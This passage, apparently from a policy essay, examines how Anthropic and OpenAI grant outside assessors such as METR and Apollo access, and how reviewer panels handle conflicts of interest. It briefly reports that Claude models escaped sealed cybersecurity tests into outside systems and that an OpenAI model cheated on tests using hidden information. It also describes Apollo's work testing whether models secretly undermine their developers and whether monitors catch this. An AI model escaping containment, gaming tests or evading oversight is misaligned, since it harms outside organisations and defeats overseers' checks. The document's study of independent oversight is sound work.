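METR's proposal also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. For experiments, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. These terms are a useful standard because METR has done more of these reviews than almost anyone and has experienced the problems the terms would address. They are not neutral, though, because METR wrote them for work it hopes to do itself.

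Anthropic announced terms close to these the next day. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Withholding the architecture details could matter for safety, since a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

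METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the information. These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports, which Anthropic could have blocked.

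Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's terms for other assessors are still more restrictive. Organisations in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, with redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR was the only assessor in the top tier in October.

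According to Infobae, Anthropic said that evaluators of advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet that standard, although Anthropic says it will consider giving the organisation more access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, with which it has other commercial ties. It was in early talks with Hugging Face as well.

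Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. METR's team is also smaller. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its internal documents. Krell is right that they will miss things, but they could still do useful work if they chose their own subjects, because Anthropic's staff would not know in advance which records METR would examine, much as Gujarati auditors did not know which readings engineers would re-check.

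By early October, METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. METR's list of updates up to 5 November does not include a report on these incidents. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic made cuts to METR's November review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. If the October rules applied to this review, their supposedly narrow categories were wide enough to let Anthropic remove evidence about one of the review's central questions.

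### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the four would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including versions of models from different stages of training, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment required. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed with other companies in September.

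The table compares the agreements, using the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published and details that Mowshowitz and Mother Jones reported.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
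| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Short pilot | Apparently none | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Pre-approved researchers | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Short pilot | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

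Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It can remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

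Apollo also needs permission to publish what employees tell it, unless it can establish the same facts independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's records or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but readers learn little from a refusal unless Apollo can also say roughly what the missing information was about.

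METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It can test versions of the model saved during training, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed for an alignment assessment, which would survey misbehaviour more broadly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, the one training run METR is examining may contain only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI and METR also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but did not settle its scope.

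Goodfire's work is closer to research assistance than to independent review, since its main readers are the people building the models. It may well make the models safer, but a panel that wrote mostly for the institute's own scientists would not tell the board much about whether the institute was doing well.

### Whether this was employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, gave her reasons in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In her view, interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

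The rules on interviews may be the most serious weakness. At Peach Bottom, engineers who worked alside the operators, not visiting teams, reported them sleeping. An OpenAI employee who knows of a similar problem may not be on the approved list, and telling the company before talking to Apollo could make the conversation feel risky, especially after the dismissals. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately.

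Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

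OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. It said that there were no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, thought the agreements were a reasonable first step.

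The agreements go beyond the contracts of 2025. Apollo can explain what OpenAI removed from its reports, and METR can choose what to look for in a major training run instead of checking claims that OpenAI selected. OpenAI is also right that an assessor can answer some questions without an employee's access. For example, Transluce can judge whether a set of tests leaves out an important danger without reading anyone's messages.

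Judged by METR's proposal, OpenAI's terms are clearly weaker than Anthropic's. METR can talk to Anthropic's staff much as a colleague would and publish assessments of the company's practices. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements includes an assessment of whether the company follows its own safety rules. An assessor could therefore find that a test works well without learning whether managers had ignored its results. OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 that would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models.

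## Who can review AI safety research, and who pays them

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because few organisations could take its place. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Andrew Freedman estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent checks of AI companies. The evaluators' expertise varies widely, and most need something from the companies they examine.

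### The people who could do it

Developers' own staff know the most about their models. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says internal teams carry out the main risk assessments, and outsiders confirm claims or add expertise "where appropriate". Researchers at one developer can also examine another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025.

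Non-profit assessors such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce can compare methods across companies, but they are small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, excluding its leaders, so the six people it placed at Anthropic equal almost a quarter of that number. One of the 25 is Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as chief scientist of Redwood Research. Two assessors that sign the same report may therefore be less independent of each other than they appear.

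These organisations are also new to this work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders.

Commercial assessors include Goodfire, the security company Irregular and the consultancy Accenture. A large consultancy can move staff onto a project faster than a small non-profit, though it has to recruit AI specialists from the same labour market. Government institutes may know about threats that nobody can discuss publicly. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of these institutes, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

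Academics can judge statistics and experimental design, but few have enough computing power to repeat a developer's experiments. Some also work with developers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* mentions OpenAI's collaboration with a Stanford research centre on a large set of tests for language models.

Safety engineers from other industries have the fewest ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a reviewer of Google DeepMind's safety case, founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety. But he has also worked for the British government on AI evaluations. He told NPR that reviewers need expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of people at the companies.

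Nobody seems to have counted how many people move between developers and assessors, but individual cases are easy to find. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic and that Josh Engels came from DeepMind. Former employees know where a company's evidence is likely to be weak, but they may also have friends there.

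Moves in the other direction, from assessor to developer, could do more harm. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors may later accept jobs at companies they have evaluated. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason to soften criticism. METR's *Careers* says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR pays this much because it needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she has still struggled to hire enough researchers. METR can match a developer's salary, but as a non-profit it can't offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary.

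### Fees, free models and access

Assessors disagree about whether to take money from the companies they review. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Almost all its funding comes from other donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and METR also earns a small amount by advising the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models.

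Apollo Research usually asks developers to pay a fair market price for evaluations, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should become a normal industry. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and discloses in its public reports whether they did.

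OpenAI compensates assessors with either funding or subsidised computing and does not tie payment to favourable results, according to a blog summary of the terms by Stan Ventures, a marketing company. Assessors may still have a reason to please the company if they hope to be hired again. The auditors in Gujarat gave false readings without a bonus for each one because they knew that the factory would decide whether to rehire them.

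METR avoids that problem by refusing fees, but developers still give it free early access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that stopped supplying them could disrupt much more than METR's review of that developer. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its access to models and computing gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies.

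Access can also be too short to be useful. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. Under AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio and other assessors wrote, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the shortfall. It could have refused, but then OpenAI would have had less outside advice about biological risks.

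SecureBio also has a larger financial tie to OpenAI. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to the part of SecureBio that detects disease outbreaks. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, and the two have almost identical boards. A separate SecureBio division with its own leaders and budget evaluates AI models, and the grant gives OpenAI no formal control over what SecureBio publishes. But the evaluators know that a harsh report could annoy people who might give their colleagues more money.

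### Donors with money in AI companies

Money from charities can also have links to developers. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) recommends grants paid for mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article critical of these arrangements, estimates that this money has made up 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017, or about $336 million. But it also gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. These claims cannot both be right, so the percentage is at best a rough guide.

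The records of individual organisations are more reliable. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and its *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient in 2026, worth about $26 million in total. Depending on a few large donors can be dangerous even when they have no stake in a developer. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's tax filings show that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood had savings, but an assessor without savings might have accepted almost any offer of work.

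In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. Some of the links are documented, but the most serious part of the allegation is not.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns shares in Anthropic | Documented. Moskovitz has said so himself |
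| Coefficient has personal ties to Anthropic | Documented. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei |
| Coefficient helps to fund METR | Documented only for the past. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022, but METR does not name Coefficient among its current donors |
| Another investor in Anthropic has links to METR's funding | Documented. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, and Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic |
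| These ties made METR's reviews more favourable | Alleged, without direct evidence |

METR's list of donors is incomplete, so it does not rule out current funding from Coefficient. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna had donated up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient. That is a fair correction, but if the foundation that owns the shares also funds Coefficient's grants, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

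*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but objects that nothing prevents it. Coefficient does require staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships.

### Reviewers' shares and assessors' investors

A reviewer's own shares create a more direct conflict of interest than a donor's shares do. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors recruit from AI companies, whose former employees may own shares they have not been able to sell. If a reviewer has $2 million in a developer's shares and her report lowers the price by 2 per cent, she loses $40,000, far more than the fee for serving on a Dutch academy panel.

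Apollo does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company work on that company's evaluation. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. There seem to be no public figures on how many assessors' employees own shares in AI developers. Those shares should become easier to sell as developers go public. Anthropic planned to do so in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

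A developer can also own part of an assessor. Anthropic invested in the $50 million round that Goodfire announced in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a major investor in Anthropic. Goodfire now studies OpenAI's models during training, so OpenAI has reason to be careful about what it shows a company backed by its main rival. The investment would also make Goodfire a poor choice to judge Anthropic.

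Accenture, whose evaluators are joining Anthropic, also has a business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release about the evaluators addressed this potential conflict. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's evaluators may well be honest, but their employer could lose more by angering Anthropic than it earns from the evaluation.

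### Six reviewers for one developer

Suppose a developer appoints six people to judge its safety research on a ten-point scale. Personal ties, dependence on the developer and assumptions common in the field could all affect their scores. The last column gives an invented figure for how much each person's conflict raises or lowers the score she gives.

| Reviewer | What she knows | Her own conflict | Effect |
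|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Which internal tests the staff distrust | Friends at the company and $2 million in its shares | +1.0 |
| Academic | Statistics and experimental design | A research grant from the developer | +0.5 |
| Non-profit assessor | How other developers run similar tests | Needs access to the next model | +0.5 |
| Government scientist | Secret information about weapons and attackers | None assumed | 0 |
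| Rival developer's researcher | How to train and monitor such models | Her employer gains if the developer looks bad | −0.8 |
| Nuclear safety engineer | How accidents get past safeguards | None assumed | 0 |

Suppose everyone except the engineer shares assumptions that add another 0.5 points. Their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2 for the engineer, who knows less about AI. If these errors are independent, the panel's expected squared error is 0.63.

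Recusal works best for the former employee. Criticism of any part of the research could lower the value of her shares, so she would have to withdraw from the whole review. The panel's error would then fall to 0.51. If she sold her shares instead, she could stay without a financial stake, but she would still have friends at the company. The panel could also interview her and leave the scoring to others, which would let it use most of what she knows.

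The academic and the rival's researcher also have obvious conflicts. But if both were recused along with the former employee, the error would rise to 0.92, because the panel would have only three readers and the harshness of the rival's researcher would no longer offset the assessor's leniency. An academic with no grant from the developer could replace the current one. Replacing the rival's researcher would be harder, because most people who have trained frontier models work for a developer or used to.

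Keeping a reviewer who works for a rival developer just to balance the other reviewers would be unwise, because nobody knows how large their biases are. She might also be lenient, since a strict standard could soon apply to her own employer. The developer under review would have good reason to hide its trade secrets from her. American nuclear operators could lend engineers to one another more easily because most sold power in different regions and so didn't compete.

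Recusing the assessor would help little, because any replacement with similar experience would also want access to the next model. The government scientist might have a conflict that the table leaves out, if her government wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Replacing her with a colleague would not remove that conflict, because they have the same employer. If her institute funded the assessor's organisation, as the UK's institute helps fund METR, she and the assessor might also be reluctant to contradict each other.

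Replacing the former employee with a second safety engineer would reduce the error to 0.47, slightly better than leaving the seat empty. The second engineer helps, even though her individual errors are larger, because she doesn't share the others' assumptions. With different numbers she might not help, so it matters how much AI specialists' assumptions mislead them.

### Do insiders share the developers' blind spots?

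AI insiders share many methods. METR helped propose the kind of safety policy that most major developers now use, which ties a company's safeguards to its models' abilities. When METR reviews a report written under such a policy, it is partly judging an approach it helped create.

Their methods for biology overlap in a similar way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Four of its eight authors worked for METR or SecureBio. METR also advises the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If a widely used method fails to detect a danger, the developer, the assessor and the regulator could all miss it.

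Reviewers and AI company staff also mix socially. METR has disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Social contact may lead people to worry about the same dangers even when nobody is trying to influence anyone.

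Still, people who use the same methods can reach different conclusions. The acceleration at Anthropic surprised METR's team, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that research was accelerating, so METR's staff had not simply adopted the companies' view. But the surprise also suggests that assessors can share a mistaken belief of their own.

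Insiders have published many unwelcome findings. In April 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering SecureBio's grant, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave the information in another form. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers, has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information.

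These examples are good evidence that assessors don't just write what developers want. They are weaker evidence that assessors have no blind spots, because a reviewer can report the problems she knows about without fear and still overlook others. Some alarming findings may also help the developer's business. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed worried safety researchers, but it may have impressed investors shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Nothing suggests that METR intended this, but the possible benefit to Anthropic makes the finding a poor test of METR's willingness to harm the company.

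Experts from outside AI would miss different things than AI researchers do. A nuclear engineer reading Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report might have asked what could make the monitoring fail, but she could easily have accepted the company's first answer about training pressure, which METR knew enough to question. The review of DeepMind's safety case doesn't show which kind of expert is better, because its team included both.

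A better test would be to give the same risk report to a group of AI specialists and a separate group of safety engineers. Suppose the specialists find 12 flaws and the engineers find 10, with six in common. The engineers found half of the flaws that the specialists found. If they also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, including four that neither group noticed.

Now suppose the second group consists of AI specialists too. They also find 10 flaws, but nine are already on the first group's list. The same calculation gives a total of about 13, and the two groups have already found 13 between them, so the review looks complete. But if AI specialists share a blind spot, the estimate is too low because it leaves out the flaws they all overlook. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison on a developer's safety research.

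## Rules for choosing, paying and protecting a panel

Nearly everyone who can judge a developer's safety research has some tie to the field, so a panel needs rules that limit the influence of those ties. Two American sets of rules are useful models. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) applies to experts who advise the US government through the Academies. Federal agencies follow a 2004 bulletin on peer review from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), published in the Federal Register (2005).

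### Who appoints the panel

The National Academies choose their own committees, whoever pays for the study. OMB lets an agency choose the reviewers of its own work. The agency may hire an outside body to choose them instead, and it must consider asking scientific societies and the public to suggest reviewers.

The Gujarat experiment supports outside appointment because auditors reported more pollution when the factories had not chosen them, although the experiment also changed the payment rules. But an outside body can also choose badly. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reported that the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group, examined 21 of the Academies' committees and concluded that one in five members had direct ties to industries with a stake in the outcome. According to CSPI, Congress had by then required the Academies to avoid direct conflicts unless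 a member's expertise was essential and unavailable elsewhere. Some of the members with ties may have qualified for that exception, and a tie doesn't prove bias.

The institution under review should be able to object to candidates and give its reasons, because it may know something the appointing body does not, for example that a candidate is about to join a competitor. But it should not nominate candidates, since it could choose people who already admire its work.

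Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contracts for AI auditors so that developers cannot shop around for the most convenient terms. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of the audits. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in the contract terms.

### What members must disclose

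Members of the Academies' committees must disclose much more than the conflicts that would disqualify them. They list relevant jobs, directorships and advisory work from the past five years, paid or unpaid. This covers work for organisations that could gain or lose from the committee's findings and those that have taken a public position on a central issue. Members also list their own public statements on such issues. The Academies disclose all this when the committee forms and again in its report.

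The rule on public statements can expose some insider conflicts. A neuroscientist who had argued in print for her imaging method would have to list the article, even if she had no connection with the institute under review. But the rule would not reveal an assumption that everyone in her field takes for granted.

The National Academies began publishing conflicts of interest in their reports in 2017, after news that some members had not disclosed industry relationships (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). The watchdog group POGO (2021) still thought the rules left too much to the Academies' judgement. It wanted the broadest possible disclosure and a public justification for every exception.

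*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling panel members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a standing committee reads the declarations in confidence. Confidentiality may attract candidates who want to keep their finances private, but the public then has to trust the committee.

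Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN's AI panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They also argue that disclosure is not enough without recusal rules and a committee to apply them. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their incentive, which supports their argument.

### What disqualifies a member

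Under the Academies' policy, people cannot serve on a committee if its findings could directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The same applies to current employees, paid advisers and board members of an organisation with such an interest. The Academies make an exception only when they cannot find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict.

OMB tells agencies to "adopt or adapt" the Academies' policy for reviewers from outside government, but its own rules differ in several ways.

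| | National Academies | OMB bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | No conflict if the scientist won the grant on merit and can run the study and publish freely | Generally no conflict if the scientist proposed the work and won a competition with peer review |
| Sponsor's own employees | Can serve if they bring something unique, have no part in related policy and do not compromise the committee's independence | Barred from the most important reviews, with a rare exception that needs a cabinet secretary's or deputy secretary's approval |
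| Unavoidable conflicts | The Academies must publish them | The agency should consider publishing them |
| Repeat service | No limit in this policy | Agencies should rotate reviewers where they can |

OMB is stricter about the sponsor's employees and repeat service, while the Academies are stricter about publishing conflicts. Neither set of rules disqualifies the neuroscientist for depending on grants that use her method. The Academies let someone with strong opinions serve if she is open to changing her mind, and they may add members who disagree with her to balance the panel.

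The Academies also don't treat ties to friends, co-authors or former students as disqualifying conflicts. That may be reasonable for a committee on fuel standards, but a panel that judges one laboratory needs something like the Dutch rule on friendship and recent collaboration. Those ties had large effects in the Spanish promotion records.

The Academies' rules would exclude a reviewer with $2 million in an AI developer's shares. They exempt any single asset worth less than $15,000, so someone with $14,000 in each of five AI companies could apparently serve. The rules set no minimum for income, so even a small consulting fee from the developer would disqualify a reviewer. An academic with a grant from the developer could serve if she had won it on merit and could publish freely, but not if it came with a publication veto like the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

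Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and that other team members should at least disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. Many AI experts own such shares or recently left a developer, so applying strict rules to everyone could leave too few auditors. A recent employee could answer a narrow technical question for the team without leading the audit.

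### How the EPA excluded its own grant holders

An earlier draft of OMB's bulletin would have barred scientists with agency funding from reviewing influential information, according to the Center for Effective Government's *OMB's Peer Review Proposal Improved But Still Flawed*. OMB dropped that restriction, reasoning that an agency has little influence over a scientist who wins a grant for her own idea in open competition.

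In October 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar exclusion for its roughly 22 scientific advisory committees. Until then, scientists with EPA grants could serve if they stayed out of matters that would specially affect those grants, according to a case summary by Midpage (2020). The new one-page directive barred outside members who held any EPA grant. A serious argument for the ban is that a scientist who hopes to renew a grant might hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it.

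The new rule replaced a form of recusal with removal from the panel. Courthouse News reports that one scientist lost his seat on the EPA's Science Advisory Board after refusing to give up a grant for research on water quality. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) describes legal briefs arguing that the EPA would lose many of its best advisers. Competition for the grants is intense, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. The EPA also funds work on new environmental problems, where few other people have much expertise.

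After President Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board fell from 77 to 50 per cent. The American Institute of Physics took these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The directive probably contributed, but the EPA's leaders were also choosing new members. GAO found that in fiscal year 2018 they appointed 20 people to two committees without the written staff recommendations that the agency's process required. It found a large shift in make-up, region or turnover at only four of the 18 EPA committees it compared.

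The directive covered money from the EPA but not from the companies the EPA regulates. A one-sided rule like this can make a panel more biased. Suppose a ten-member committee has five grant holders who lean 0.4 points towards the agency and five industry employees who lean 0.4 points the other way. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the committee's expected squared error is 0.10. Replacing the grant holders with people who have no stake raises it to 0.14, because nothing offsets the industry members' lean. Replacing them with more industry employees raises it to 0.26.

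Scientists and advocacy groups sued in three federal courts. Two judges dismissed their cases because they thought courts had no power to review the directive, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The third judge, in New York, ruled against the EPA in February 2020. Appeals courts then revived the two dismissed cases, the First Circuit on 23 March (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, 2020) and the D.C. Circuit on 21 April.

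The New York court had meanwhile struck down the exclusion on 15 April. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, the EPA could no longer exclude grant holders as a class, but it did not have to reopen the membership of existing committees. The people it had already appointed could therefore stay.

The D.C. Circuit objected that the EPA had not properly explained its change of policy. E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’* quotes Judge David Tatel, who wrote that the agency had ignored how the policy would affect its legal duties to use science. None of this established that grant holders are unbiased, and the EPA might have been able to defend a similar rule with better reasons.

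A rule that excluded everyone who takes money or free access to models or computing from AI developers would remove METR, Apollo Research and many academics from AI panels. It would still allow people employed by groups that campaign against those developers.

### Mixing insiders and outsiders

OMB wants reviewers with competing scientific views because their disagreements may sharpen a review. The Academies look for a balance of disciplines and perspectives, but they also consider whether a committee includes their own elected members, who are often insiders because they are leaders in established fields.

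We can use the error formula to estimate when outsiders are worth including by comparing a panel of seven insiders with one of four insiders and three outsiders. We assume the same individual errors as before and a bias that only insiders share.

| Insiders' shared bias | Seven insiders | Four insiders, three outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

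The mixed panel is more accurate only if the shared bias is larger than about half a point, and nobody knows how large it is among AI safety researchers. The case for outsiders is still good, because a single member can point out a serious flaw that the others missed. But outsiders need time to learn the subject, and insiders who teach them may pass on their own assumptions.

### Who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, about what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

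A fund like this would reduce an assessor's fear of losing its next contract, as pooled payment was meant to do in Gujarat. But the proposed formula is based on capital spending, which mostly pays for data centres and chips, so a developer that rents its computing could train equally dangerous models and contribute very little. A levy on total computing costs would be fairer. The fund's managers would also have a lot of power over a small field, and an assessor might avoid offending them as it now avoids offending a developer.

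Another safeguard, used in financial auditing, is to limit how much of a firm's income comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat 10 or 15 per cent as the point where an auditor's independence is in doubt. If all clients paid equally, an assessor would need at least ten to stay within a 10 per cent limit. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit.

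They also discuss payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but recommend more research before anyone chooses a model. Insurers would want accurate reports because they pay for accidents, and the insurer of American nuclear operators demanded to see inspection reports. But an insurer loses no more than its policies cover, so it has less reason to pay for research into a disaster that would cost far more than that.

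### What evidence the panel can demand

For the most important reviews, OMB requires agencies to give reviewers enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions behind the main findings. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors get "only the minimum information necessary". It also says developers may decide when to involve assessors and how deeply.

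*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that deeper access takes up employees' time and could lead to leaks. It argues that companies can limit leaks with, for example, temporary accounts, records of every file an assessor opens and secure reading rooms. The more basic problem with a "minimum" is that a developer may not realise which evidence an outsider needs.

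Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that assessors can have to a model. At the lowest level, assessors can ask the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial documentation, and at the highest they can examine and retrain the whole model. These levels suit tests of what a model can do, but a panel judging a research programme would have more use for a list of abandoned studies than for the ability to retrain the model.

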